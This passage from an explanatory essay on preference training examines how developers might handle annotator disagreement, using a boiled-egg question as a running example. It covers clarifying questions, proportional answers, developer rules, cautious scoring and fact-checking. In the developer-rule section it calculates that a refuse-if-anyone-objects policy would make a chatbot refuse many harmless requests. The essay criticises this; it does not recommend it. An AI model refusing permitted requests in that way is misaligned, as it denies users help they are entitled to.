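The chatbot could ask, "Do you want just the times, or a full explanation?" Suppose a user values the right egg answer at 5 and the wrong one at 1. With 60% of users wanting the long answer, always giving it is worth 3.4 on average. Asking first is worth 5 minus whatever the user loses by waiting, so it is better if that loss is less than 1.6. If 95% of users wanted the long answer, always giving it would be worth 4.8, and asking would be better only if the loss were less than 0.2, which a cook whose pan is boiling over may exceed.

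Clarifying questions are most useful when the request is unclear, which Zhang and colleagues found in about a fifth of diverging pairs. But using a language model as the judge during training may teach the chatbot not to ask them, because the judge in their study scored clarifying questions lower than answers that covered several readings of the request.

A chatbot can skip the question if it already knows enough about the user, either from the conversation or from a personal reward function like those described in the previous section. A user who writes "I'm at the stove" should get the short answer. *Reflections and New Directions* counts this kind of personalisation as steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate problem, because predicting one person's choices doesn't show that a model represents the disagreement in a population.

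They also warn that a changed response may not be faithful, because a model might react to the word "cook" with a stereotype of what cooks want. To check, researchers can measure how far the model's answers are from those of real cooks, with and without the label. The label helps only if it reduces that distance.

#### Answering in proportion

Preference matching aims for distributional pluralism, which has the drawback described earlier. On the egg question it satisfies 52% of users, while always giving the long answer satisfies 60%. It suits tasks such as predicting a survey result, where the proportions are the answer. Even then, a close overall match can leave out a view. If people split 70–20–10 over three answers and the model gives those answers 70%, 30% and 0% of the time, only 10% of the probability is misplaced, but the third answer never appears.

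### Following a rule set by the developer

Developers can also decide the matter themselves. For questions like the egg one, they might tell the chatbot to give the shortest complete answer and offer to explain. This overrules three of the five annotators, but a beginner who gets the short answer can ask for more, while a cook who gets the long one has already lost the time. A vote count doesn't reflect this difference.

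A written rule is predictable, and outsiders can read it and argue with it. Annotators can also apply it, which removes much of the disagreement from the next round of data. But its effects depend heavily on its wording. Zhang and colleagues mention a policy of refusing whenever anyone thinks complying is unsafe. Suppose each annotator has a 5% chance of calling a harmless request unsafe. With four annotators per request, the chatbot would refuse 19% of harmless requests. With ten it would refuse 40%, and with a hundred it would refuse nearly all of them. A threshold, such as refusing when at least a fifth of annotators object, wouldn't become stricter each time the developers hired more annotators.

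### Objections to acting on disagreement

#### Bland answers and a few objectors

Scoring cautiously, by a low quantile of readers' ratings, can favour dull responses. Suppose 98% of readers rate a poem 5 and 2% rate it 1, while everybody rates a second poem 2. At the 1% quantile the first poem scores 1 and the second scores 2, so the second poem ranks higher even though 98% of readers preferred the first.

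This objection is serious for extreme quantiles but weaker for mild penalties. With λ at 0.4, the first poem scores 4.70 and wins easily. As a further safeguard, DARC's most successful variant favors a smaller spread only among responses that are already close to the best. Developers can also apply strong caution only to requests where a bad answer could do real harm, and use none for poems.

DARC's higher average ratings suggest that its raters didn't find the chosen responses dull. But they judged responses to separate prompts, and blandness may become annoying only after a person has read many similar answers.

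#### Errors that look like differences of taste

Suppose one answer about boiled eggs claims that they keep for two months in the fridge, and only two of the five annotators know that this is wrong. The vote looks like any other three-to-two split. Treating the comparison as a tie would remove the training signal against the claim, and an Overton-style response might present the claim as one of several opinions. Retesting the annotators wouldn't expose the problem, because people who believe the claim will vote the same way again.

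Cautious scoring does better here because the two informed annotators widen the spread. But for the same reason, it would also mark down a correct answer that contradicts a popular belief.

When people disagree because a response contains an error, the remedy is to check the facts before counting the votes, and to label the correct response as the winner even if the vote went the other way. This would take some work, as errors were a cause of disagreement in up to a quarter of the diverging pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined. Checking won't settle every such pair, because people can agree that a response contains a small error and still disagree about whether the error outweighs a clearer explanation.

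#### Who decides which disagreements count

Every option in this section depends on a judgement about whose disagreement is legitimate. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) accepts disagreement about how good each response is, as when one annotator rates a pair "good" and "normal" and another rates it "good" and "bad", but filters out labels that contradict the recorded preference. By that standard, the cooks' ratings of the egg answers are errors. Overton pluralism raises the same problem, because somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable.

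The way developers divide people into groups also affects how much influence each view has. Wu and Bodhwani point out that if every perspective gets equal weight, splitting one perspective in two increases its influence even though nobody has changed their mind. Listing "long with altitude" and "long with peeling tips" as separate preferences would give long answers two-thirds of the weight.

Ordinary training also involves choosing whose preference counts. When it uses the majority label, that choice depends on who happened to be hired and which responses they saw. If developers state a rule for making the choice, other people can at least challenge it.

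Developers can also look at the cases before choosing a rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues encourage them to read the responses for which the model predicts a wide spread, so that they can anticipate problems before deployment. This is nearly essential with current detectors, because most of the pairs they flag aren't strongly divisive, and a developer who automatically relabelled them all as ties would discard many clear preferences.
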